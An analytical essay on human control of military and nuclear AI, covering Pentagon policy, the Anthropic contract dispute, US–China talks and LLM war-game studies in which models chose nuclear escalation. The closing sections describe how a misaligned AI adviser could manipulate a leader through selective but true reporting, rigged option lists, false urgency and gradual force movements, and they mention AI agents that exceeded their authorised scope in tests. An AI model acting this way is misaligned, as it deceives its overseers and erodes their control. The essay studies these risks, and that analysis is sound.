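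States without nuclear weapons have asked for the widest controls. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned about AI in early-warning systems and in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the UN conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

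### The systems around the launch decision

Shanahan supports the rule that humans must decide on a launch, but he thinks it is the easy part, because the danger of automating a launch is well understood and automation is fairly simple to forbid. It is harder to decide what to do about everything that informs the decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks connect to them or could.

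An error in one AI model could pass through several others before it reached a commander. AI in an intelligence system outside nuclear command could also shape what a president believes about an attack, without the president knowing AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He worries more about AI agents, which act on their own across networks, because enforcing prohibitions on an agent is harder than giving it a task.

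In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it analyse large streams of data, according to Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). His statement is consistent with every promise about launch, because it concerns only data analysis. Whether it is consistent with the promise about "informing" decisions depends on which analysis counts as critical and how closely people check it.

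A ban on AI in these supporting systems would also have drawbacks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also detect faulty sensors, which matters because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But software that recognises a launch may still be unable to determine whether it is an attack, since that depends on the political situation. Shanahan would accept outright bans where studies show that the combined risks are too great, and asks military leaders to begin those studies now.

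### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The armed forces must design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

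Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what kind of target. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve before the weapon fires, though people often assume it does. It does require realistic testing, and a weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander set. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator.

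Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve.
2. Before the forces receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

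The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The president appoints the civilian under secretaries, so there is some political control, but they approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone fires it. By contrast, Thatcher's ministers knew which cruiser they were discussing when they changed a general rule. The directive does not require a president or defense secretary to approve a particular use, and the "human judgment" it protects can be a junior officer's.

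Two exemptions from the review matter for escalation. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, even if software suggested them. The second covers supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The directive binds the American armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Frudd also reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

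### The dispute over contract limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed about who should set such limits. Anthropic's terms barred two military uses of its models: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement on 26 February that current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and that military decisions belong to the government, not companies. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either forbidden use, that law and policy already covered both, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products,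 and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

OpenAI, a competitor, then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, often does not require a person to approve an attack, which weakens this limit.

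Hegseth had a reasonable point about accountability. Feaver and Kohn's "right to be wrong" belongs to elected leaders, and voters cannot remove a software company's chief executive. Amodei's claim about reliability is separate, because the Pentagon's authority to decide how it uses a model does not make the model reliable enough for the task.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred term for AI. China's account the next day called it an AI dialogue but was otherwise nearly the same. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, in which the governments promise talks on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

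According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired a first session in September, and the next was due on 27 November. In a speech that month, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two sides were still establishing the incident channel and that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models.

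Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, both countries need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree which ones to tell each other about. He suggests that one such incident might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Such a warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either military may automate.

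Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's major achievements.

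No written statement from the talks included the agreement on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The claim that the agreement covers military decisions therefore depends on statements by American officials. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

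### Acts too small for the rules

Bessent described two rules that differ greatly in scope. A requirement that humans be involved in every military decision would cover even a single shot. A ban on autonomy only in "major" actions depends on what counts as major, which neither leader has defined. The destroyer captain in the hypothetical island dispute probably would not have called his one missile a major operation.

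Requiring human involvement would not have helped in that case, or when Soviet generals had the U-2 shot down over Cuba. People already controlled the weapon both times, but their political leaders did not control the decision. A person with no political authority and no knowledge of what their government is trying to negotiate could satisfy every rule described here except the American law on carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

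The destroyer's case is also close to one of the exemptions in Directive 3000.09. If the ship had an automatic defence system and the captain had switched it on, the system could have fired at the fast, low aircraft while he supervised. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a conflict.

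An international rule for such small acts would be hard to write and harder to enforce, because an opponent who sees a missile leave a ship cannot tell whether a person or a program fired it. Leaders can still set limits for their own forces through rules of engagement. The prime minister in the island dispute could have ordered ships near the island to keep their defences out of automatic mode, accepting that they might be slower to stop a real attack.

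## How AI models choose in simulated crises

Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority to generals whose records he knew. A leader who let an AI model make a choice that could escalate a crisis would have no such record to rely on. The evidence on how the model would behave comes from simulations with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the results conflict. In one study, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. In another, models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers. In a third, they picked the most aggressive option once in 720 decisions.

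### A nuclear crisis as a game

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 warheads, a small but advanced army and a cautious young president. The other has 347 warheads, 140 army divisions and an erratic premier. A turn has four steps:

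1. Each model assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces an intention (the signal) and separately chooses an action, which need not match.
4. The program reveals both actions at once and shifts territory towards the side that chose the higher rung on an escalation ladder.

The ladder has 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight are concessions, and ten involve nuclear weapons, some only as a threat. Payne gave the models a description of each option but not its numerical value. He also added a 5 to 15 per cent chance that any nuclear-level action would accidentally land one to three rungs higher than the model intended. The other side was not told that it was an accident.

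### Nuclear use and the missing concessions

| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure may slightly overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because it covers every action at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher rungs are threats against cities. Players made such threats three times when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident after choosing a lower rung. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike.

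No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times (6.9 per cent of decisions). Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules probably explain much of this. Any territory one side gained, the other lost, and even proposing a ceasefire counted as a concession. Several briefings also included warnings that backing down would bring further challenges or cost the country its allies. Payne's scoring did not allow for a bargain that gave both sides something, like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev made to end the missile crisis. But the rules cannot explain everything, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under them without going further than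 announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight.

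GPT-5.2 won because it began to escalate. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so a government that had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it unlikely to escalate that far. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

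Payne's explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on human ratings that favour restraint, which raised its threshold for escalation without forbidding it. He accepts that nobody outside the company can confirm this.

He also accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. One deadline briefing said that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and another said that defeat would end in the leaders' imprisonment or execution. The mineral contest is better evidence of the deadline's own effect, because the country stood to lose only technology and money.

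### Single questions about nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) gave models a written situation and a fixed list of answers, with no opponent and no score. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concerned escalation. In these, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use conventional force, to threaten nuclear force, or to use nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

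Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, with Baidu's ERNIE lowest and Zhipu's GLM highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a president who asked twice might be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time but not the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often.

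The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a model's advice depends on the language of the question. Nine models were asked to advise a country on the last move of a ten-round contest. Only that country had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear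 use.

Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages. When the two sides held equal shares of the disputed resource, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent in that situation, but in French it launched every time. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

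Poor translation does not explain the drop, which also appeared when Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up the moral cost of a launch, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent thinks the language may carry associations from Japan's experience of atomic bombing, but this is hard to test because companies do not disclose their training data.

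### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes in a prompt alter the answer so much, a careful user might be able to make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), using a war game adapted from an experiment by Rivera and colleagues. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

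| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to think first about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think first about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear attacks disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature, but one small model and ten runs of each version are limited evidence for that conclusion. The scores also do not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score could reflect prudence or surrender.

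Prompts can also increase escalation. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Whoever writes a model's instructions has some indirect control over it, much as a leader has over military forces through rules of engagement, and a careless sentence could weaken that control.

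### A study that found almost no escalation

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, had tested whether models, like people, take more risks when they are losing. Five models faced a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a blocked trade route, each described once as a chance to gain and once as a threat of loss. They had three options:

- negotiate, for a certain half point
- match the opponent, for an even chance of one point
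- escalate, for a one-in-four chance of two points

All three are worth half a point on average. In the maritime crisis, models matched the opponent 75 per cent of the time when they faced a loss and 45 per cent when they stood to gain. They escalated once in 720 valid decisions across the three English scenarios, and in 12 of 245 decisions in a French version of the border dispute.

Payne concluded that the language of diplomacy and crisis makes models behave like responsible statesmen. But when he gave them the same odds in a question about a sports team trailing with two minutes left, they took the biggest gamble 86 per cent of the time. In the later study, GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons in a similar position, when it was losing and almost out of time.

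### Why the results conflict

| Study | What escalation could win | Most extreme choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, crisis game | Territory, and with enough of it the game | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, because the questions had no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | Launches in 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, situation and language |
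| Elbaum and Panter | Nothing the game measured | 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game before any changes |
| Payne, risk study | The same average result as negotiating | Escalation once in 720 decisions |

Model age is not the main reason these studies' results differ. Three of them tested GPT-5.2, which launched in every English run of Touchent's contest, chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and escalated either little or a great deal in Payne's game, depending on the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 was cautious in one of Payne's two studies and aggressive in the other. Age may still matter elsewhere, since the risk study also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Mistral-7B was a weak model even in 2025.

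The models' choices depended more on what a player could win. Models launched most when a launch was certain to win and carried no penalty, and hardly ever escalated when escalation usually failed and offered no more than talking. Payne's crisis game always produced a winner. By contrast, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes included stalemates and pauses.

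The studies also offered different options. In the risk study, "escalate" did not mean a nuclear strike. Payne used a long escalation ladder, so a player could approach nuclear use in small steps, while Jensen and colleagues offered the full escalation as a single choice.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games rather than single answers, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include one. Choices in a crisis are not independent, but a low rate per choice can still produce a high rate per crisis.

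Nobody dies in these simulations, so a model that treats them as a game may be answering sensibly. People launch nuclear attacks in war games too, as some groups did in those Schneider and colleagues ran. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

### What would be better evidence

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, a War on the Rocks critique from April, begin with the "alarming headlines" that such experiments had produced. Payne himself called his results "sobering" in Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, but his paper is cautious about what they prove. He writes that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions, that his scenarios are deliberately artificial, and that 21 games can reveal major patterns but not establish all of them statistically. He also expected newer versions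 to replace his models soon, and they might behave differently. His figure of 95 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how likely an AI system would be to start a nuclear war.

Current models and people should play the same games under identical rules and briefings, with and without a deadline in the same scenario. If experienced officials also reached nuclear use in most of Payne's games, the result would be better evidence about the game than about AI. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

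In these studies the models played leaders or advised them. None of the studies tested whether a model would obey a political limit that was making it lose a battle, which is the largest gap for a leader thinking of delegating decisions to one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during computer security tests. Those tests did not involve war, but they give a leader reason to doubt that a model will stay within its orders.

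A useful experiment could be based on the Kargil conflict. The model would command an air force under a prime minister's order not to cross a ceasefire line. Researchers would then make the order harder to follow by having the model lose aircraft and by placing targets just out of reach. They would record whether the model obeyed, asked for permission, or made an exception without asking, as Tipnis did. They could also have the prime minister withdraw an attack order at the last minute, or test whether the model passed on news that might change his mind, such as a report that an enemy cruiser had turned away.

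## Whether leaders would let AI make these choices

Leaders who would not trust a general with a decision that could widen a war seem unlikely to trust a machine with it. This argument from history has four premises:

1. Leaders usually try to keep the choices they think could widen a war.
2. Their reasons for keeping those choices from generals apply at least as strongly to machines.
3. AI offers nothing valuable enough to outweigh those reasons.
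4. Leaders lose control of a choice only if they decide to give it up.

The historical cases mostly support the claim that leaders try to keep these choices, though there are exceptions. Eisenhower gave a few generals authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions because he feared that an attack would cut him off. Washington trusted Ridgway, so it gave him a power over bombing that it had hidden from MacArthur. Leaders probably also step in less often than famous crises suggest, because historians rarely write about patrols that leaders left to their captains and that passed without trouble.

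### Why a leader might refuse

A leader who hands a choice to a machine still gets the blame for the result. Truman could dismiss MacArthur, but nobody can punish software, so voters would blame whoever had allowed its use. An opponent might not believe a leader who said an attack was a malfunction, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same thing.

Political limits are also hard to write down in advance. Keating's Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz in which Kennedy programs an automated system to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the blockade of Cuba. Such a system might well have attacked the *Bucharest*, a tanker that the Navy found inside the quarantine line and let through. Kennedy could hardly have listed his exceptions beforehand, because he made them day by day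 as he learned what Khrushchev was doing.

Stephen Herzog, a scholar of nuclear policy, gave Keating an example of a software decision that few leaders would think to forbid. In his scenario, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, the launch fails, and battle-management software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The new plan is efficient, but it leaves China seconds instead of minutes to work out whether a nuclear attack has begun.

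Other limits are easier to specify. Vajpayee's ban on crossing the Line of Control can be written as a set of coordinates, and a drone with reliable navigation might stay on the right side of the Line better than a pilot who cannot see it from his cockpit. The difficulty of writing limits in advance therefore gives leaders more reason to reserve for themselves the decisions that depend on an opponent's intentions than to keep machines away from every border.

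Opponents also need to know who decides, since they can bargain with a president but not with a program. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. One group knew how much AI its nuclear-armed rival used, and the other did not. Players in both groups worried that the rival's software might misread extra surveillance as a hostile act. The group that did not know used diplomacy more, but the two groups' strategies did not differ significantly. CSIS also believes that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, but the games did not test this because they did not offer players that choice.

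### Why a leader might delegate

Speed is the most obvious attraction. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis game in which players learned that an AI ship-defence system was 25 to 30 per cent more effective when it fired without waiting for a person. Many of the decisions leaders have guarded most closely allowed more time than ship defence does. Kennedy had an afternoon to consider the reprisal for the U-2, and Thatcher's ministers needed about 20 minutes to change their rule. A leader could let a machine defend a ship and keep the decision about retaliation, but a defensive shot may itself widen the conflict, as it did for the destroyer captain.

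A leader may also fear being cut off from their forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, suggests, as Schwartz and Horowitz do, that nuclear-armed states are more likely to automate in dangerous ways when they are less sure they could retaliate. Eisenhower addressed this fear by choosing human deputies, but a dictator might think his deputies would overthrow him.

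Such a leader might also expect a machine to obey better than a general. A machine has no allies in the opposition party, as MacArthur did, and does not judge when best to ask the prime minister a question, as Tipnis did. However, Lamparth and colleagues write that nobody can currently guarantee how an advanced language model will behave, and that further training only makes some choices more likely. An enemy could also try to control the machine by feeding it false data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* treats this risk and the lack of any data on how to fight a nuclear war as major obstacles to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

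Perfect obedience would not remove the danger either, since the destroyer captain obeyed his orders. By some accounts, an officer on the submarine B-59 prevented a nuclear launch by arguing with his captain.

### What advisers chose in crisis games

The most relevant evidence on willingness to delegate comes from the game that Lamparth and colleagues describe. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, helped design it. *AI GONE AWRY Game*, an archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas (2024), dates the game from August 2023 to November 2024.

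In the version that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, 214 national security experts formed 48 teams and played deputies to the senior members of an American president's National Security Council. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan. The group's commander wanted to switch on an AI defence system that nobody had used in a crisis, and the president asked for a recommendation. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

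Teams could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person decided whether to fire, or leave both tasks to people. They could also tell the ships to hold fire until the president approved. The designers randomly told teams that the system judged threats correctly either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time. They also randomly gave teams either a well-trained crew or one with only basic training.

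Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, though with only 48 teams, the game could have missed a moderate effect. If the result is right, an AI system's accuracy may do little to change advisers' minds about using it, whether they start out reluctant or willing.

Keating played the game in autumn 2025 as a Chinese general whose AI system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group that day required a person to give the final order to fire, and none dropped that requirement as the crisis worsened. The script then had the system malfunction and kill American troops anyway. The players' refusal to let the AI fire on its own supports the argument from history, although they were advisers in a conference room, not leaders with ships at risk. They also relied on the AI to tell friend from foe, so the person giving the final order would have depended on that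 identification.

### Closer supervision

AI could also give leaders more control than they have now. Software set to report any change of course could have alerted Thatcher's ministers that the *Belgrano* was sailing away. Similar software could have alerted Johnson that clear weather was about to allow a raid on Hanoi while a Polish diplomat was offering terms.

Some of the technology exists. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), American commanders in the war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. RUSI suggests that AI analysis could also help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

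A leader's attention is limited. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy followed individual freighters while a U-2 strayed over Siberia. Software could search every report for such dangers, but it would then determine which of them reached the president. A leader who used AI to supervise the armed forces more closely would therefore also depend more on the AI.

### Three ways to lose a choice without giving it up

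Leaders can lose control without deciding to give it up, and the assumption that they can't is the weakest premise. There are at least three ways a machine can end up making a choice that the leader still formally makes.

An adviser can influence a decision by selecting the options a leader sees. Johnson chose from target lists that officers had already shortened to suit him, and AI could shorten a list in the same way. If software offers a president three kinds of strike and no option to wait, it has largely settled whether to attack before the president reads the list. On the Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what having a human in the loop means if that person gets all their information from AI.

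A leader can also approve a rule without seeing what it will allow. Israel's Lavender system searched databases for suspected fighters in Gaza, and early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, the most important decision was what level to accept. Even if a system's estimates are accurate, about one in ten of the people it identifies with 90 per cent confidence will be the wrong person. A minister could approve that threshold in a short meeting without seeing the names of the people identified.

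Rules for conventional weapons may also affect nuclear choices. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports experts' concern that decisions about nuclear and conventional escalation are becoming harder to separate. A president who keeps control of the nuclear decision could still face it sooner because he approved a rule for conventional weapons months earlier.

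Approval can also become too fast to involve any judgement. *Preventing a flash war*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a scenario in which software warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land linking Poland to Lithuania. The software proposes several responses, and commanders have minutes to choose. They cannot check the warning or consult their contingency plans, so they may trust the software, and their own judgement becomes "a procedural step".

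A person approves the action in all three cases, so each case could satisfy most official promises of human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what that means.

### Two hundred requests an hour

Suppose a war produces 200 requests an hour for a leader's approval, and each takes three minutes to understand. Every hour of war then needs

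200 × 3 = 600 minutes,

or ten hours of attention. A leader who never slept could consider 20 requests an hour properly, or give all 200 about 18 seconds each.

Even at far lower rates, a leader could not make every decision personally. The 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966 averaged roughly 12 an hour. Spending three minutes on the decision for each one would have taken President Johnson more than 14 hours a day.

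The leader in the example can therefore approve only categories of attack, such as attacks on radar sites more than 50 kilometres from a border. Deputies could share the work, but at least ten would have to be working at any moment, and they would be making the choices rather than the leader. The leader might instead use software to pick out the requests that could widen the war.

Suppose two of every 200 requests are dangerous in this way. The software catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

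- Each hour it sends the leader about 12 requests, which take about 35 minutes.
- Each day it misses two or three dangerous requests, which go ahead under the general rules.

The numbers are invented, but with any such filter, a leader who wants fewer false alarms will miss more of the choices he meant to make himself. Someone also has to define which requests are dangerous, which is as hard as writing down political limits in advance.

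### How readily people follow a machine

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person can reject bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes people less likely to reject it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to fatal accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The automatic tracking and identification systems failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's identification of it, which Kahn and colleagues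 say was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, which might be wrong, and participants could change their own. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and had either been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing and training.

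People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

These rates measure reliance on advice rather than error, because they include changes made after good advice as well as bad. Participants had correctly identified only about 53 per cent of the practice aircraft, barely better than chance, so many of them were sensible to take advice.

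Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
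| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the same easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was human. Military training may explain this, but so may timing, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

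The figures for rejecting correct advice are less informative. They cover about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so they seem to include people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answer.

The cadets' results are encouraging for cases where junior officers check a machine's work against a clear guide, but a president deciding whether an opponent needs another day to reply has no such guide. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which could matter just as much in a crisis.

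### An adviser with other aims

The advisers in these experiments made random errors, but a misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from those of the people relying on it, would tend to err in a particular direction, even if its aims were not hostile. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expects military AI to aim at winning, and warns that such a system might escalate to win a battle and thereby start a wider war. James Johnson told Keating that an AI built around fixed goals could, without malfunctioning, overlook chances to de-escalate.

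Such a system could influence a leader while reporting only true information. Suppose 20 indicators bear on whether an attack is coming, and four of them suggest that it is. If the system passes on those four and only two of the others, two-thirds of the indicators the leader sees point to an attack, instead of one-fifth, so the danger looks much greater.

An AI could limit a leader's options by leaving out a private message to the other side, or by presenting the strike it prefers alongside two that no leader would accept. It could also tell the leader to decide within ten minutes when he has an hour. Woodward created similar urgency with his signal about the *Belgrano*, but he shared the ministers' aim of protecting the fleet, and the staff at Northwood could see what he was doing.

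A misaligned system could do more if it commanded forces. Even if the leader still approved every attack, the system might keep moving ships to places where a clash was likely, with each move within its orders, until the leader had to choose between fighting and an embarrassing retreat.

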